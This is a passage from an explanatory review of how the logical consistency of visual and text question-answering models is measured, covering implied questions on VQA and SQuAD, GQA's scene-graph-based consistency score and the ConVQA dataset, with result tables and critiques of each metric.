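The SQuAD implications therefore test a narrower kind of consistency than the VQA ones. Each asks about a different part of a single statement, not about a weaker fact or one that the source answer rules out. In the Zhenjin example, the question and the answer are swapped. Later researchers also tested language models on this kind of reversal.

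### Whether people accept the implications

Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers check the generated questions in two ways. First, they drew 100 implications and 100 original questions at random from each dataset. Five workers saw each question with its image or paragraph, rated it from 1 to 5 for grammar and naturalness, and judged whether its answer was right. The average scores for generated and original questions were almost the same.

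This shows that the implied questions are about as good as the rest of the dataset, which is a modest standard because the original VQA questions contain errors, such as "headwater" for "headwear" in a question about what a man is wearing. The check also doesn't show that the implied answers follow from the source answers, since the workers could see the image and might have confirmed an answer that was true only by coincidence.

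The second check addressed this. Workers saw the source question and its answer but no image or paragraph, and had to answer the implied question assuming the source answer was right. They could decline if they didn't have enough information. For comparison, they also got 100 control questions per dataset, drawn from other questions about the same image or paragraph. For each question, Ribeiro and colleagues took the majority response of the five workers.

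| | VQA, implied | VQA, control | SQuAD, implied | SQuAD, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers gave an answer | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, where they answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

With 100 questions in each column, these percentages correspond to 96 confirmed implications for VQA and 92 for SQuAD. Workers answered 13 of the VQA control questions, ten of them correctly, and four of the SQuAD ones, two of them correctly. So people could nearly always work out the implied answer from the source answer alone, but could rarely work out the answer to an unrelated question. For samples of this size, the true confirmation rates could plausibly be 90% to 98% for VQA and 85% to 96% for SQuAD.

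The sample is too small to judge each kind of implication separately. If it had the same mix as the coverage figures, about 24 of the 100 VQA implications were mutual exclusions. If all four failures were of that kind, one in six mutual exclusions would be invalid. The examples give some reason for concern. Of the ten VQA questions that Ribeiro and colleagues picked at random for their appendix, five have a mutual exclusion, including the questions about stone and the "area" on the clock tower. The other three ask about an orange couch, a third pizza topping and the unchristian home.

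More fundamentally, the workers only had to find the expected answer, not consider whether other answers would also be right. A question like "Who died in 1285?" may have several right answers, but the consistency score assumes that only the expected one is right.

For SQuAD, the paragraph usually limits the possible answers, because a model can choose only from the names in it. But sometimes the paragraph contains a second plausible answer. One source question asks which company Tesla worked for in 1881, and the answer is the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The implied question is "Who worked for the Budapest Telephone Exchange in 1881?", with the answer "Tesla". According to the paragraph, Tesla moved to Budapest to work there under Ferenc Puskás. "Ferenc Puskás" is therefore arguably correct too, but the test would count it as inconsistent.

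The program made grammatical mistakes on other SQuAD items. One source question was who designed the plaster work in the Art Library, and its answer was Reuben Townroe. The program attached "in the Art Library" to the verb and produced "Where did Reuben Townroe design the plaster work?", which is about where he did his designing. Another source question was how the fees at one group of schools compare with those at others, and its answer was "much higher". QA2D seems to have handled "how" by adding "by", which had worked in a sentence about families who earned money by the harvests of their tenants. Here it produced a question ending "compare to those at which schools by much higher?", with the expected answer "other".

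### The VQA results and a model that only says "yes"

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three VQA models, trained with publicly available code. SAAA is a fairly simple baseline, Count has a component for counting objects, and BAN (bilinear attention networks) uses a more elaborate method for relating words to regions of the image. Each model answered every implied question without access to its earlier answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on ordinary VQA questions and their conditional accuracy, pooled over implications. The last row shows the score one would get by answering "yes" to every implied question.

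| Model | VQA accuracy | Equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |
| Always "yes" | – | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75.6% |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from the averages, none above 75%, that the models don't really understand the concepts behind many of their correct answers. They point out that random guessing would give 50%, which makes 75% look halfway to perfect. The constant "yes" in the last row is a less favorable comparison. With the coverage figures as weights, it scores

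(56.8 + 50.2) / (56.8 + 50.2 + 34.6) = 107.0 / 141.6 = 75.6%.

This calculation rests on three assumptions. One is that the right answer to the first two kinds is always "yes", which Goel and colleagues confirm for the set they generated with the same rules. The ten random questions in the appendix are also consistent with this assumption. They have 21 implications in total, and the right answer to 16 of them (76%) is "yes".

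The second assumption is that the kinds occur in the test in proportion to their coverage, which is consistent with the averages Ribeiro and colleagues report. Weighting each model's three scores by coverage gives 73.0% for SAAA, 75.6% for Count and 72.6% for BAN, all within 0.7 points of the reported averages. Weighting the scores equally gives 69.7%, 72.0% and 70.3%, which are clearly too low.

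The last row describes a model that answers source questions as real models do but answers "yes" to every implied question. A model that said "yes" to everything would get very few source questions right, so its conditional accuracy would be measured on only a small and unusual part of the data.

The constant answer scores 0.6 points higher than Count, the best of the three models. This gap is about as large as the errors in these assumptions, so the two do about equally well. An average near 75% therefore can't show whether a model connects its answers at all.

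The separate scores are more useful. Each equivalence question contains the right answer to its source question, and each mutual exclusion question contains a wrong one. A consistent model should accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. SAAA accepted the right answer 76.6% of the time but failed to reject the wrong one 57.7% of the time, a difference of 18.9 points. The difference was 24.0 points for Count and 23.5 for BAN. It would be 100 for a model that was always right and 0 for one that guessed or always answered "yes". So the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly. The comparison is a little rough because some source questions have an equivalence but no mutual exclusion.

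The ranking of models also depends on how consistency is measured. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that more accurate models are not necessarily more consistent. This is true of the averages, since BAN is more accurate than SAAA but has a slightly lower average. However, ranking the models by the difference between the two acceptance rates gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with SAAA lowest, then BAN, then Count. BAN's average is low largely because it answers "yes" less often, which lowers its score on two kinds of implication and raises it on only one.

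In an independent test, Goel and colleagues trained their own copies of BAN, Pythia and BUTD (winner of the annual VQA competition in 2017) and evaluated them on implications from VQA v2.

| Model | VQA v2 accuracy | Equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 63.6% | 64.3% | 71.1% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| BAN | 65.4% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 61.1% | 69.0% |
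| Pythia | 64.7% | 69.7% | 76.4% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

BAN appears in both tables. Its overall score is 3.5 points lower here, but its score on mutual exclusions is 10.7 points higher, and the difference between its acceptance rates rises from 23.5 to 28.2 points. This copy of BAN is therefore less consistent than the first on average, but better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, which is another measure of consistency. The likely reason is again that it answers "yes" less readily.

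For Pythia the difference is 37.4 points, much larger than BAN's, although Pythia is slightly less accurate on ordinary questions. This is better evidence than the averages for Ribeiro and colleagues' observation that accuracy and consistency can diverge. The two tables are not directly comparable, because the models were separate copies and the rules covered about 60% of source questions in one and 67.3% in the other.

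### Why the models fail on "n + 1"

The lowest scores came from the mutual exclusions that ask about n + 1 things when the right count is n, where all three models did much worse than guessing. SAAA gave the expected "no" in 35.3% of cases, BAN in 32.2%, and Count, which was built for counting, in only 22.4%.

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of numbers in VQA's questions, which gives models little practice in interpreting them. The design of Count shows why a counting component would not help. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) introduced it to fix a flaw in soft attention, which VQA models use to focus on parts of an image. Soft attention gives each region a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the regions. A single cat gets a weight of 1. Two identical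 cats get 0.5 each, and their average is the same as for one cat, so the number of cats is lost.

Zhang and colleagues therefore count from the attention weights before they are scaled to add up to 1. An object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, often several for the same one, and the attention mechanism gives each box a weight aᵢ near 1 if it is relevant to the question and near 0 if not. The counting component treats the boxes as points in a network and links every pair with strength aᵢ · aⱼ, including each point with itself. It then weakens or removes links to correct for overlapping boxes, which probably show the same object. If V distinct objects remain, the links add up to V², so the count is the square root of their sum. For example, three cats give nine links and a count of √9 = 3.

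The component passes this count to the part of the model that chooses the answer. On VQA v2, adding the component raised accuracy on questions with a number as the answer from 46.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on yes/no questions hardly changed, from 83.0% to 83.1%, which fits the failure on n + 1. To answer "Are there 2 birds?", a model has to compare its count with the "2" in the question, and the counting component has no step for that. The rest of the model would have to learn the comparison from its training data, where such questions are rare.

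This explains why the models don't get these questions right, but a model that simply couldn't compare numbers might be expected to score around 50%. Scores of 22% to 35% mean that the models favor the wrong answer. They may ignore the number and treat "Are there 2 birds?" as "Are there birds?". They would then say "yes" whenever they found a bird, which is right for "Is there 1 bird?" and "Are there any birds?" but wrong for n + 1. This would also explain why Count has the highest scores on equivalences and necessary conditions and the lowest on n + 1, since a model that is better at finding birds would say "yes" more often.

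The photograph of the single bird does not fit this account, because Count answered that there were no birds in it. Asking about a much larger number would be a better test. A model that ignores the number should answer "yes" to "Are there 9 birds?" as often as to "Are there 2 birds?", while a model that only has trouble telling nearby numbers apart should answer the first question correctly more often than the second.

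### The SQuAD results

For SQuAD, Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models from 2017 and 2018. BiDAF reads the question and the paragraph together to find the span. The second model is BiDAF with ELMo, an early method of representing words according to their context. The other two are R-Net and Mnemonic Reader. F1 in the table is the standard SQuAD score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

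| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Subject | Direct object | Adjective | Preposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6% | 65.9% | 75.1% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3% | 68.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The averages are close to those for VQA, but no constant answer would do well on SQuAD, because the right answer is a different phrase each time. A score of around 72% therefore requires the ability to find information in the paragraph. However, scoring by word overlap is generous, and a stricter rule could only lower these figures.

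The scores also don't show how much the answers depend on each other, because Ribeiro and colleagues don't report accuracy on implied questions whose source question the models got wrong.

All four models scored lowest on direct objects. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, in which only about 12% of questions ask about the direct object, as in "Who did Hayk defeat?", while 53% ask about the subject, as in "Who is Moses?". The evidence for this is thin, because all four models scored higher on adjectives and prepositional phrases than on subjects. If frequency in training were the main factor, they should do especially well on subjects. Three of the models also scored only 1.5 to 2.3 points higher on subjects than on direct objects, while the plain version of BiDAF scored 4.7 points higher.

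The four models also differ little in consistency, with averages within two points of each other. Mnemonic Reader, the most accurate, ranks second in consistency. Adding ELMo to BiDAF raised its F1 score by 3.4 points but its average consistency by only 0.8.

### How many of the violations are real

Only 4% or 8% of the generated implications are invalid, but these are overrepresented among the violations. A model that answers sensibly will tend to fail an invalid item, because the expected answer is wrong or is only one of several good ones.

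For SQuAD, workers failed to confirm 8 of 100 implications, and the models violated between 27 and 29 of every 100. If the models violated all the unconfirmed implications, these would account for 27% to 30% of the violations. For VQA, the same calculation gives 15% to 16%. These are upper estimates, since a model can answer a badly worded question correctly, and the generous scoring for SQuAD accepts some answers that a stricter rule would reject. Even at these upper estimates, most violations involve implications that workers confirmed. But a model that made no mistakes might still score only about 92% on the SQuAD implications.

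*Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (Chen, Jin and Xie, 2021) presented QAAskeR, a software testing method that asks a system further questions about the knowledge in its earlier answers and looks for disagreements. It found violations in over 80% of valid cases. In *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a successor, QAAskeR-plus, on the question answering model UnifiedQA. Two researchers then judged whether the reported faults were real, using a sample of 100 from each of three datasets. They judged 73% to be real on SQuAD2, an extended version of SQuAD, but only 34% on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions.

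Liu and colleagues used a strict standard that also rejected questions no person would naturally ask, so some of the faults they dismissed were real errors by the tested model. Their own method produces better questions but shows the same pattern. It picks a phrase or relation from the paragraph and has a large language model write a question with that answer. The language model then answers the question five times, and the method discards the question unless the most common answer matches the intended one. After this and some simpler checks, 97% to 98% of the questions for SQuAD2 were correct, but only 81% of the reported faults were real for questions about phrases, and 74% for questions about relations.

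Questions with several right answers remain a problem when the system under test is a large language model. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations, of which 62% were real faults. False alarms were common when the model had to name the relation between two things in a text. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that answers "singer" the first time and "author" the second has not contradicted itself.

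## GQA: implied questions computed from scene graphs

Ribeiro and colleagues start from questions that people wrote, so they have to use rules to derive each question's meaning from its grammar. Hudson and Manning instead use a program that generates questions from a structured description of a photograph. The program builds each question from a formal record of its meaning, so working out what the answer implies never requires parsing free text.

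### From photograph to question

The structured description is a scene graph. Each object in the graph has a name, a box marking its position and usually one to three attributes, and links between objects record their relations. In the sample graph that Stanford publishes with the data, a chair is "brown", "wooden" and "small", and links labeled "on" and "near" connect it to two other objects. Most of the graphs come from Visual Genome, in which crowd workers annotated about 108,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning collected 5,000 more for the test set.

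The crowd workers used their own words, so the graphs needed cleaning. Hudson and Manning fixed typos, merged synonyms and removed rare or vague terms. They sorted the remaining terms into a hierarchy of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations, in which an apple, for example, is a fruit. Visual Genome already linked its terms to WordNet, the database Ribeiro and colleagues relied on, but Hudson and Manning found these links too inaccurate to use, with errors such as classifying a game controller as an accountant.

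They also added relations that the crowd workers had left out. If the box around one object lies clearly to the left of the box around another, the graph gets a "left" relation and the matching "right" relation. They didn't do this for "above" and "below", because an object whose box is higher in the picture may simply be further away.

The program writes questions by filling in 524 patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the patterns by hand and derived the other 274 from VQA questions by replacing specific words with slots. A slot for an object can hold a description, such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", so answering a question may take several steps. The program produced 22.7 million questions about 113,018 photographs.

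Every question comes with a functional program, a list of the operations that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program is

select: table → filter: white → relate (subject, on): apple → query: color.

It finds the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and returns the apple's color.

### Working out what an answer settles

Hudson and Manning catalog 23 types of program and define which types directly entail which others. They apply these rules recursively, starting from a source question and its answer. All the questions reached this way form the source question's set E(q).

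Take "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" with the answer "yes". In the same notation, its program would be

select: plate → filter: white → relate (subject, to the left of): apple → filter: red → exist.

The table shows changes to this program that produce implied questions. Hudson and Manning list the first three questions, and the others follow by the same reasoning.

| Change | Implied question | Answer |
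|---|---|---|
| Replace "apple" with "fruit" and drop "white" | Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate? | yes |
| Start from the apple and reverse the relation | Is the plate to the right of the apple? | yes |
| Reverse the relation and ask for the object's name | What is the white thing to the right of the apple? | plate |
| Drop "red" | Is there an apple to the left of the white plate? | yes |
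| Drop the plate | Is there a red apple in the picture? | yes |
| Swap the objects but keep the relation | Is the plate to the left of the apple? | no |

Recursion adds questions more than one step away. For example, replacing "apple" with "fruit" and then removing the mention of the plate produces "Is there a red fruit in the picture?"

Some rules apply only when the answer is "no". Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *On Incorporating Semantic Prior Knowledge in Deep Learning Through Embedding-Space Constraints*, give the example "Is there a couch or a table that is not brown?" If the answer is "no", the picture can't contain a white table. If it is "yes", the picture may or may not contain one, because the object that isn't brown could be a green couch.

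### Uniqueness, absence and decoys

The answers to some questions in the table don't follow from the source answer alone. "Is the plate to the right of the apple?" and "Is the plate to the left of the apple?" both assume that there is only one apple. If a second one lies on the other side of the plate, neither question has a clear answer. The white thing to the right of the apple could also be a napkin rather than the plate. These are not strictly implications as defined at the start, because they don't hold for every image. They are valid only if something rules out the second apple and the napkin.

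The scene graph alone can't show that an object is unique or absent, because crowd workers never list everything in a photograph. Hudson and Manning therefore also run object detectors, with a low threshold so that they report objects even on weak evidence and miss fewer of them. If the detectors find no second apple, the program can write "the apple". Otherwise it uses a longer description, such as "the apple on the table". The program uses the same check for questions whose answer is "no" because an object is absent. The low threshold also makes the detectors report some objects that aren't there, so the program loses some valid questions.

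Other questions with the answer "no" need a decoy, a false but believable detail. If a girl is eating cake, the program may generate the question "Is the girl eating ice cream?". It selects decoys that commonly occur in the same relation and fit with the other objects in the scene. A sofa would be a poor decoy here, since a model could reject it without seeing the picture.

However, a believable decoy is also more likely to be true. Hudson and Manning use handmade lists to exclude alternatives that are too similar, such as pink and orange. These lists don't help when an object has two clearly different colors. An apple recorded as red may be partly green, which makes "no" a doubtful answer to "Is the apple green?". Still, checking alternatives by hand is safer than the automatic WordNet step that treated brick and stone as mutually exclusive.

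### What the official script counts

The official script, *Evaluation code for GQA*, calculates consistency as the per-source-question average described earlier. It counts a source question only if the question belongs to a smaller, balanced version of the dataset and the model's answer matches the correct one exactly. E(q) is the list labeled "entailed" in the data, excluding the source question itself. The script skips source questions whose list is then empty. Teney and colleagues report that many training questions have no entailed questions, so the score covers only part of the dataset.

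The balanced version has 1.7 million questions. Hudson and Manning created it by removing questions with very common answers, so that guessing, such as naming the usual color of an apple, works less often. But the implied questions can come from the full dataset, and the script requires the model's answers to every question in it. Guessing is likely to work better on the implied questions than on those used to measure accuracy, which weakens Hudson and Manning's argument that consistency is harder to achieve by guessing.

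The lists of entailed questions also contain paraphrases. Stanford's sample question, "Is there a red apple on the table?", has three entailed questions, two of which are also on its list of equivalent questions. Teney and colleagues found the same overlap in the actual data and removed it for their experiments. They give "Are the sneakers white, or black?" and "Are the sneakers black, or white?" as an example of equivalent questions. GQA's consistency score therefore partly measures robustness to wording, and the published figures don't separate this from consistency across implications.

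### The first results

Hudson and Manning tested several simple baselines and two stronger models, BottomUp and MAC. BottomUp is their version of BUTD, which appeared in the previous section, and MAC is a network that works through the question and image in several steps. One of the baselines, the local prior, gives every question the most common answer in its narrow group, such as questions about the color of apples.

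| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Local prior | 31.31% | 54.34% |
| CNN (image only) | 17.82% | 62.40% |
| LSTM (question only) | 41.07% | 68.68% |
| CNN+LSTM (both) | 46.55% | 74.57% |
| BottomUp | 49.74% | 78.71% |
| MAC | 54.06% | 81.59% |
| Humans | 89.30% | 98.40% |

Hudson and Manning write that models like the LSTM contradict themselves "almost half the time", but in their table the LSTM gets only about 31% of implied questions wrong. According to a footnote in a longer version of the paper, they previously calculated consistency in another way, which gave lower scores, so the phrase may be left over from then.

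The human score may also be unreliable. Hudson and Manning collected human answers to 4,000 random questions, and a random sample of that size would contain few that imply each other.

In another test, MAC received the functional programs instead of the English questions. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7%. Its consistency rose from 81.59% to 85.85%, so the share of implied questions it got wrong fell by almost a quarter, from 18.4% to 14.2%. Some of MAC's inconsistency therefore came from difficulty with English, such as synonyms and varied sentence structures, but most of it remained when the model received an unambiguous statement of what to compute.

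### Scores without the image or the question

The three models that lacked the image or the full question scored between 54% and 69%. The CNN receives only the image, so it gives the same answer to every question about it. After a correct source answer, it gets an implied question right exactly when both questions have the same correct answer. Its score of 62.40% is therefore the average share of implied questions that have the same answer as their source, among the source questions it got right. Teney and colleagues likewise found that most entailed pairs in the training data share an answer.

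This also helps the LSTM, whose only input is the words of the question. An implied question usually repeats many words from its source, so a model that relies on wording will tend to give both the same answer, and the correct answers are usually the same.

Implied questions are also often easier than their source questions. Many of the rules remove a step from the source question's program, and Hudson and Manning found that MAC did particularly well on one-step questions. This difference in difficulty alone can make a model's consistency much higher than its accuracy.

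The right baseline would be accuracy on all the implied questions, but Hudson and Manning don't report it. The closest figure they give is accuracy on "verify" questions, which ask whether something is true of the picture.

| Model | Accuracy on verify questions | Consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 65.78% | 68.68% | 2.9 points |
| BottomUp | 71.45% | 78.71% | 7.3 points |
| MAC | 75.45% | 81.59% | 6.1 points |

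These differences are much smaller than the gaps of about 28 points between consistency and overall accuracy. They are only rough estimates of how much one right answer raises the chance of another. The verify questions come from the balanced set, so they are harder to guess than the implied questions, but the implied questions include some open questions, which are harder.

### Later scores

Consistency rose quickly during 2019. *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) introduced the Neural State Machine and compared it with the top entries on the GQA leaderboard, including LXMERT (listed as LXRT). The "yes/no and choice" column gives accuracy on all questions that aren't open.

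| Model | Yes/no and choice | Open | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 71.23% | 38.91% | 54.06% | 81.59% |
| GRN | 77.53% | 43.35% | 59.37% | 88.63% |
| PVR | 77.69% | 43.01% | 59.27% | 90.35% |
| SK T-Brain | 77.42% | 43.10% | 59.19% | 90.78% |
| Dream | 77.84% | 43.72% | 59.72% | 91.71% |
| LXMERT | 77.76% | 44.97% | 60.34% | 92.84% |
| Neural State Machine | 78.94% | 49.25% | 63.17% | 93.25% |

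Accuracy and consistency rose by similar amounts from the CNN+LSTM baseline to MAC, by 7.5 and 7.0 points. From MAC to LXMERT, accuracy rose by 6.3 points and consistency by 11.3. The share of wrong answers fell by only 14% between those two models, while the share of implied questions answered wrongly fell by 61%.

These figures don't show why consistency rose faster. The newer models may have connected their answers better, or they may have improved most on the easy questions that fill the entailed lists. Accuracy on all implied questions would help distinguish between these explanations. Overall accuracy can't account for the whole difference, since GRN and LXMERT are within one point of each other in accuracy but more than four points apart in consistency.

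Scores also depend on how a model is implemented. Teney and colleagues' version of BUTD scored 53.53% for accuracy and 83.30% for consistency, compared with 49.74% and 78.71% for Hudson and Manning's version. Further training on relations between questions raised the consistency of Teney and colleagues' version to 87.83%.

The Neural State Machine beat LXMERT by 2.8 points in accuracy but only 0.4 in consistency. A much larger gain in consistency might be expected, because the model works much as the GQA questions were made. It predicts a scene graph from the photograph, turns the question into a series of instructions, and follows them from object to object. One reason for the small gain may be that a learned classifier chooses the final answer from the question and the result of the search, instead of the model reading it directly from the graph. Two related questions can therefore still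 get conflicting answers. There was also less room for improvement in consistency, on which people score 98.4%.

Published consistency scores on GQA seem to date mostly from 2019 and 2020, before today's vision-language models. Researchers still use the dataset, but often without measuring consistency. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), which studies how such models combine images and text, uses six types of GQA question and discards yes/no verification questions that are too easy, which removes many of the questions a consistency test would need. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) uses GPT-5-mini to judge GQA answers so that synonyms count as correct, whereas the official script accepts only exact matches.

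Another reason may be the extra computation. The script calculates consistency only on request, and the model must then answer all of the roughly two million questions in the full validation set, instead of fewer than 200,000 for accuracy alone.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) objects that consistency tests such as GQA's show that answers disagree, but not which answer is wrong or why. GQA's score does show which answer is wrong, because it counts only source questions that the model answered correctly. The paper is right that the score doesn't show why, since a wrong answer about the plate could come from misreading the question, missing the apple or confusing left and right.

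### Errors in the annotations

The accuracy of GQA's answers is limited by the accuracy of its scene graphs. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 questions by hand and found several kinds of problem, which they report in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A synonym or a more general word would also be right | 9.1% |
| The question is imprecise and has several right answers | 7.0% |
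| The given answer is wrong | 6.7% |
| The question could refer to more than one object | 5.8% |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3% |
| Singular or plural would also be right | 1.0% |

In one case, the given answer was that a door and a logo were the same color, although the door was white and the logo was green. In another, the question was about "the person in front of the cabinets" when two people were there.

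The scene graphs don't fully determine the dataset's own answers. *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2020) ran the correct programs on the correct scene graphs and got the expected answer in 97.71% of cases. It attributes the mismatches to incomplete and ambiguous annotations.

Many of these errors affect consistency less than accuracy. If the graph records a green apple as red, the expected answer to "What color is the apple?" is wrong, but it still implies "yes" to "Is the apple red?" A model that correctly answers "green" is marked wrong on the source question, so the script ignores the pair. If a model answers "red" and then answers "no" to "Is the apple red?", its answers contradict each other whatever the apple's real color.

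Missing objects are more harmful because they can make the implication invalid. If the graph and the detectors both miss a second apple, a model can give a sensible answer about that apple and still count as inconsistent. The example of the two people in front of the cabinets has the same problem. Synonyms cause trouble for open questions, but they hardly matter for yes/no questions, and many implied questions are yes/no questions.

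### How far the results apply to ordinary questions

People would rarely ask some of GQA's questions, such as Hudson and Manning's example about whether any fruit is to the left of "the tray the cup is on top of". The program also uses simple spatial rules, getting left and right from the positions of boxes. "To the left of the man" therefore means the viewer's left, although a person might mean the man's own left.

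Hudson and Manning assessed how realistic the questions are by training MAC on one dataset and testing it on the other. "Fine-tuning" here means further training on the dataset used for the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MAC trained only on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | VQA | 52.1% | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| VQA | GQA | 39.8% | 46.5% | 54.1% |

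They consider the first row good evidence that GQA's questions resemble those people ask. The 52.1% is about as high as the 51.6% that a simple CNN+LSTM model achieved after training on VQA itself. But it is 16 points below MAC's score when trained on VQA, so much of what VQA requires is missing from GQA. The test also measures only accuracy, and a model could transfer its ability to recognize objects without being equally consistent on both datasets.

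Part of the difference is that VQA includes questions about why something is happening, what a sign says and facts that aren't in the picture, while GQA leaves these out. This makes GQA's answers more objective and its implications easier to compute. GQA's formal structure is also a basis for other tests, including GQA-Sub, a set of simpler sub-questions from *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2022).

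GQA also has no counting questions, which make up 10.3% of VQA, so it has no counterpart to the "n + 1" questions on which all three of Ribeiro and colleagues' models did worse than guessing. A model could score close to 100% on GQA's consistency metric and still answer "one" when asked how many birds are in an image, then "yes" when asked whether there are two.

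## ConVQA and sub-question sets: logic, common sense and reasoning steps

Rules and programs like those behind GQA can derive only the implications someone has written into them. People draw many more conclusions from an answer because they know, for example, that pepperoni is meat and that yellow bananas are ripe. Several datasets test whether a model's answers are consistent in this looser sense. Some group questions about the same fact, while others pair a hard question with simpler sub-questions about things its answer depends on. A contradiction becomes harder to tell from an ordinary mistake as the link between two questions gets looser.

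### Several questions about one fact

ConVQA, a dataset by Ray and colleagues, has a logical part and a commonsense part. The logical part uses Visual Genome's scene graphs, as GQA does, but its questions are much simpler. A program takes one fact at a time from the graph and uses it to fill in a fixed list of question patterns.

| Fact in the scene graph | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is white | What color is the cup? | white |
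| | Is the cup white? | yes |
| | Is the cup black? | no |
| A man is standing near a tree | Who is standing near the tree? | man |
| | Is the man standing near the tree? | yes |
| | Is there a man? | yes |
| | Is there a tree? | yes |
| | Is [something else] standing near the tree? | no |
| | Is the man standing near [something else]? | no |

WordNet supplies the word "color" for "white", as well as opposites such as "black". Some of its entries were unreliable, so Ray and colleagues also wrote a list of opposites by hand. They left out counting questions because the annotators hadn't marked every object. They also left out objects that fill less than 15% of the image. The program produced 880,141 question-answer pairs in 255,910 sets, about 3.4 per set, for 70,292 images.

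The last two patterns in the table are the least reliable because the scene graph is incomplete. The program checks that the graph doesn't record, say, a woman near the tree, but there may still be one in the image. Hudson and Manning ran object detectors to catch such cases. Ray and colleagues instead had three crowd workers remove wrong or unnatural questions from part of the test set, which left 12,325 pairs about 725 images. Their results for the logical part come from this cleaned set.

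All the answers in a set follow from the same fact, but they don't all follow from each other. A model that correctly answers that there is a tree but wrongly answers that a woman is standing near it fails the set without contradicting itself.

### Implications that need common sense

For the commonsense part, crowd workers started from question-answer pairs in VQA v2 and wrote further questions about the same fact. Ray and colleagues told them to avoid plain paraphrases and to write questions that require common sense to answer consistently. The researchers collected about 3.5 pairs per image for 6,439 images. They then removed images that also appear in the logical part's training data, which left 3,608 images, including 1,590 for testing.

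The questions "Is the building small?" and "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" show the difference between the two parts. If the building is large, the answer to the first is "no" because large and small are opposites, and the same rule applies to other objects. If the pizza is vegetarian, the answer to the second is also "no", but working that out requires knowing that pepperoni is meat, which neither question states.

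A program would need a separate premise for almost every such question. For example, "Is the balloon the same color as tomato sauce?" depends on the color of tomato sauce.

The extra premise makes failures harder to interpret. A model that calls a pizza vegetarian and then reports pepperoni on it may have two conflicting accounts of the picture, or it may not have learned that pepperoni is meat. In the second case, its answers are compatible with everything it has learned. The score is the same in both cases. Success is just as ambiguous, because a model can answer the pepperoni question from the picture without connecting it to the earlier question.

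Some of the premises are also debatable. In one example from Ray and colleagues, a hot dog bun is processed, so the right answer to "is it healthy?" is "no". In another, two people are skiing, so the right number of snowboarders is 0. That may be true of the picture, but it doesn't follow, since a third person could be on a snowboard. Ribeiro and colleagues had workers derive the implied answers without seeing the image. Ray and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear how many of the commonsense questions follow from their source.

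### How much of the failure is incoherence

Ray and colleagues tested BUTD after ordinary training on VQA v2, where its accuracy was 63.58%. The table compares two calculated limits with the share of sets in which BUTD answered every question correctly.

| | Logical part | Commonsense part |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 70.34% | 60.03% |
| Questions per set, on average | 3.4 | about 3.5 |
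| Sets fully right if errors were independent | about 30% | about 17% |
| Sets fully right, observed | 36.25% | 26.13% |
| Sets fully right, at most | 71.36% | 59.61% |

The third row raises the accuracy to the power of the set size, which gives 0.7034^3.44 ≈ 0.30 and 0.6003^3.5 ≈ 0.17. The last row is the average accuracy within a set. The model could reach that figure only if it got every set either completely right or completely wrong.

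Most of the gap between the model's accuracy of 70.34% and its score of 36.25% on the logical sets comes from requiring correct answers to all three or four questions in a set. At that accuracy, the model would fail at least 29% of the logical sets even if its answers were as consistent as possible, and about 70% if its errors were independent. It failed 64%. On a scale from the score expected with independent errors to the highest possible score for its accuracy, the model was about a sixth of the way up on the logical part and a fifth of the way up on the commonsense part.

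Even this small advantage over independent errors is uncertain. The average of 3.4 questions per set is for the whole logical part, and the test sets may be smaller because workers removed some questions when cleaning them. If the cleaned sets averaged 2.9 questions, independent errors would produce the observed 36%. For the commonsense part, the corresponding average is 2.6.

Consistency exceeds the level expected from independent answers by more on the commonsense sets than on the logical sets, although the commonsense questions have a weaker logical link. This is probably because some questions are harder than others. On the commonsense part, BUTD got 65.49% of yes/no questions right but only 31.39% of questions with a number as the answer. If questions of one kind tend to occur in the same set, BUTD's errors will cluster by set whether or not its answer to one question is related to its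 answers to the others.

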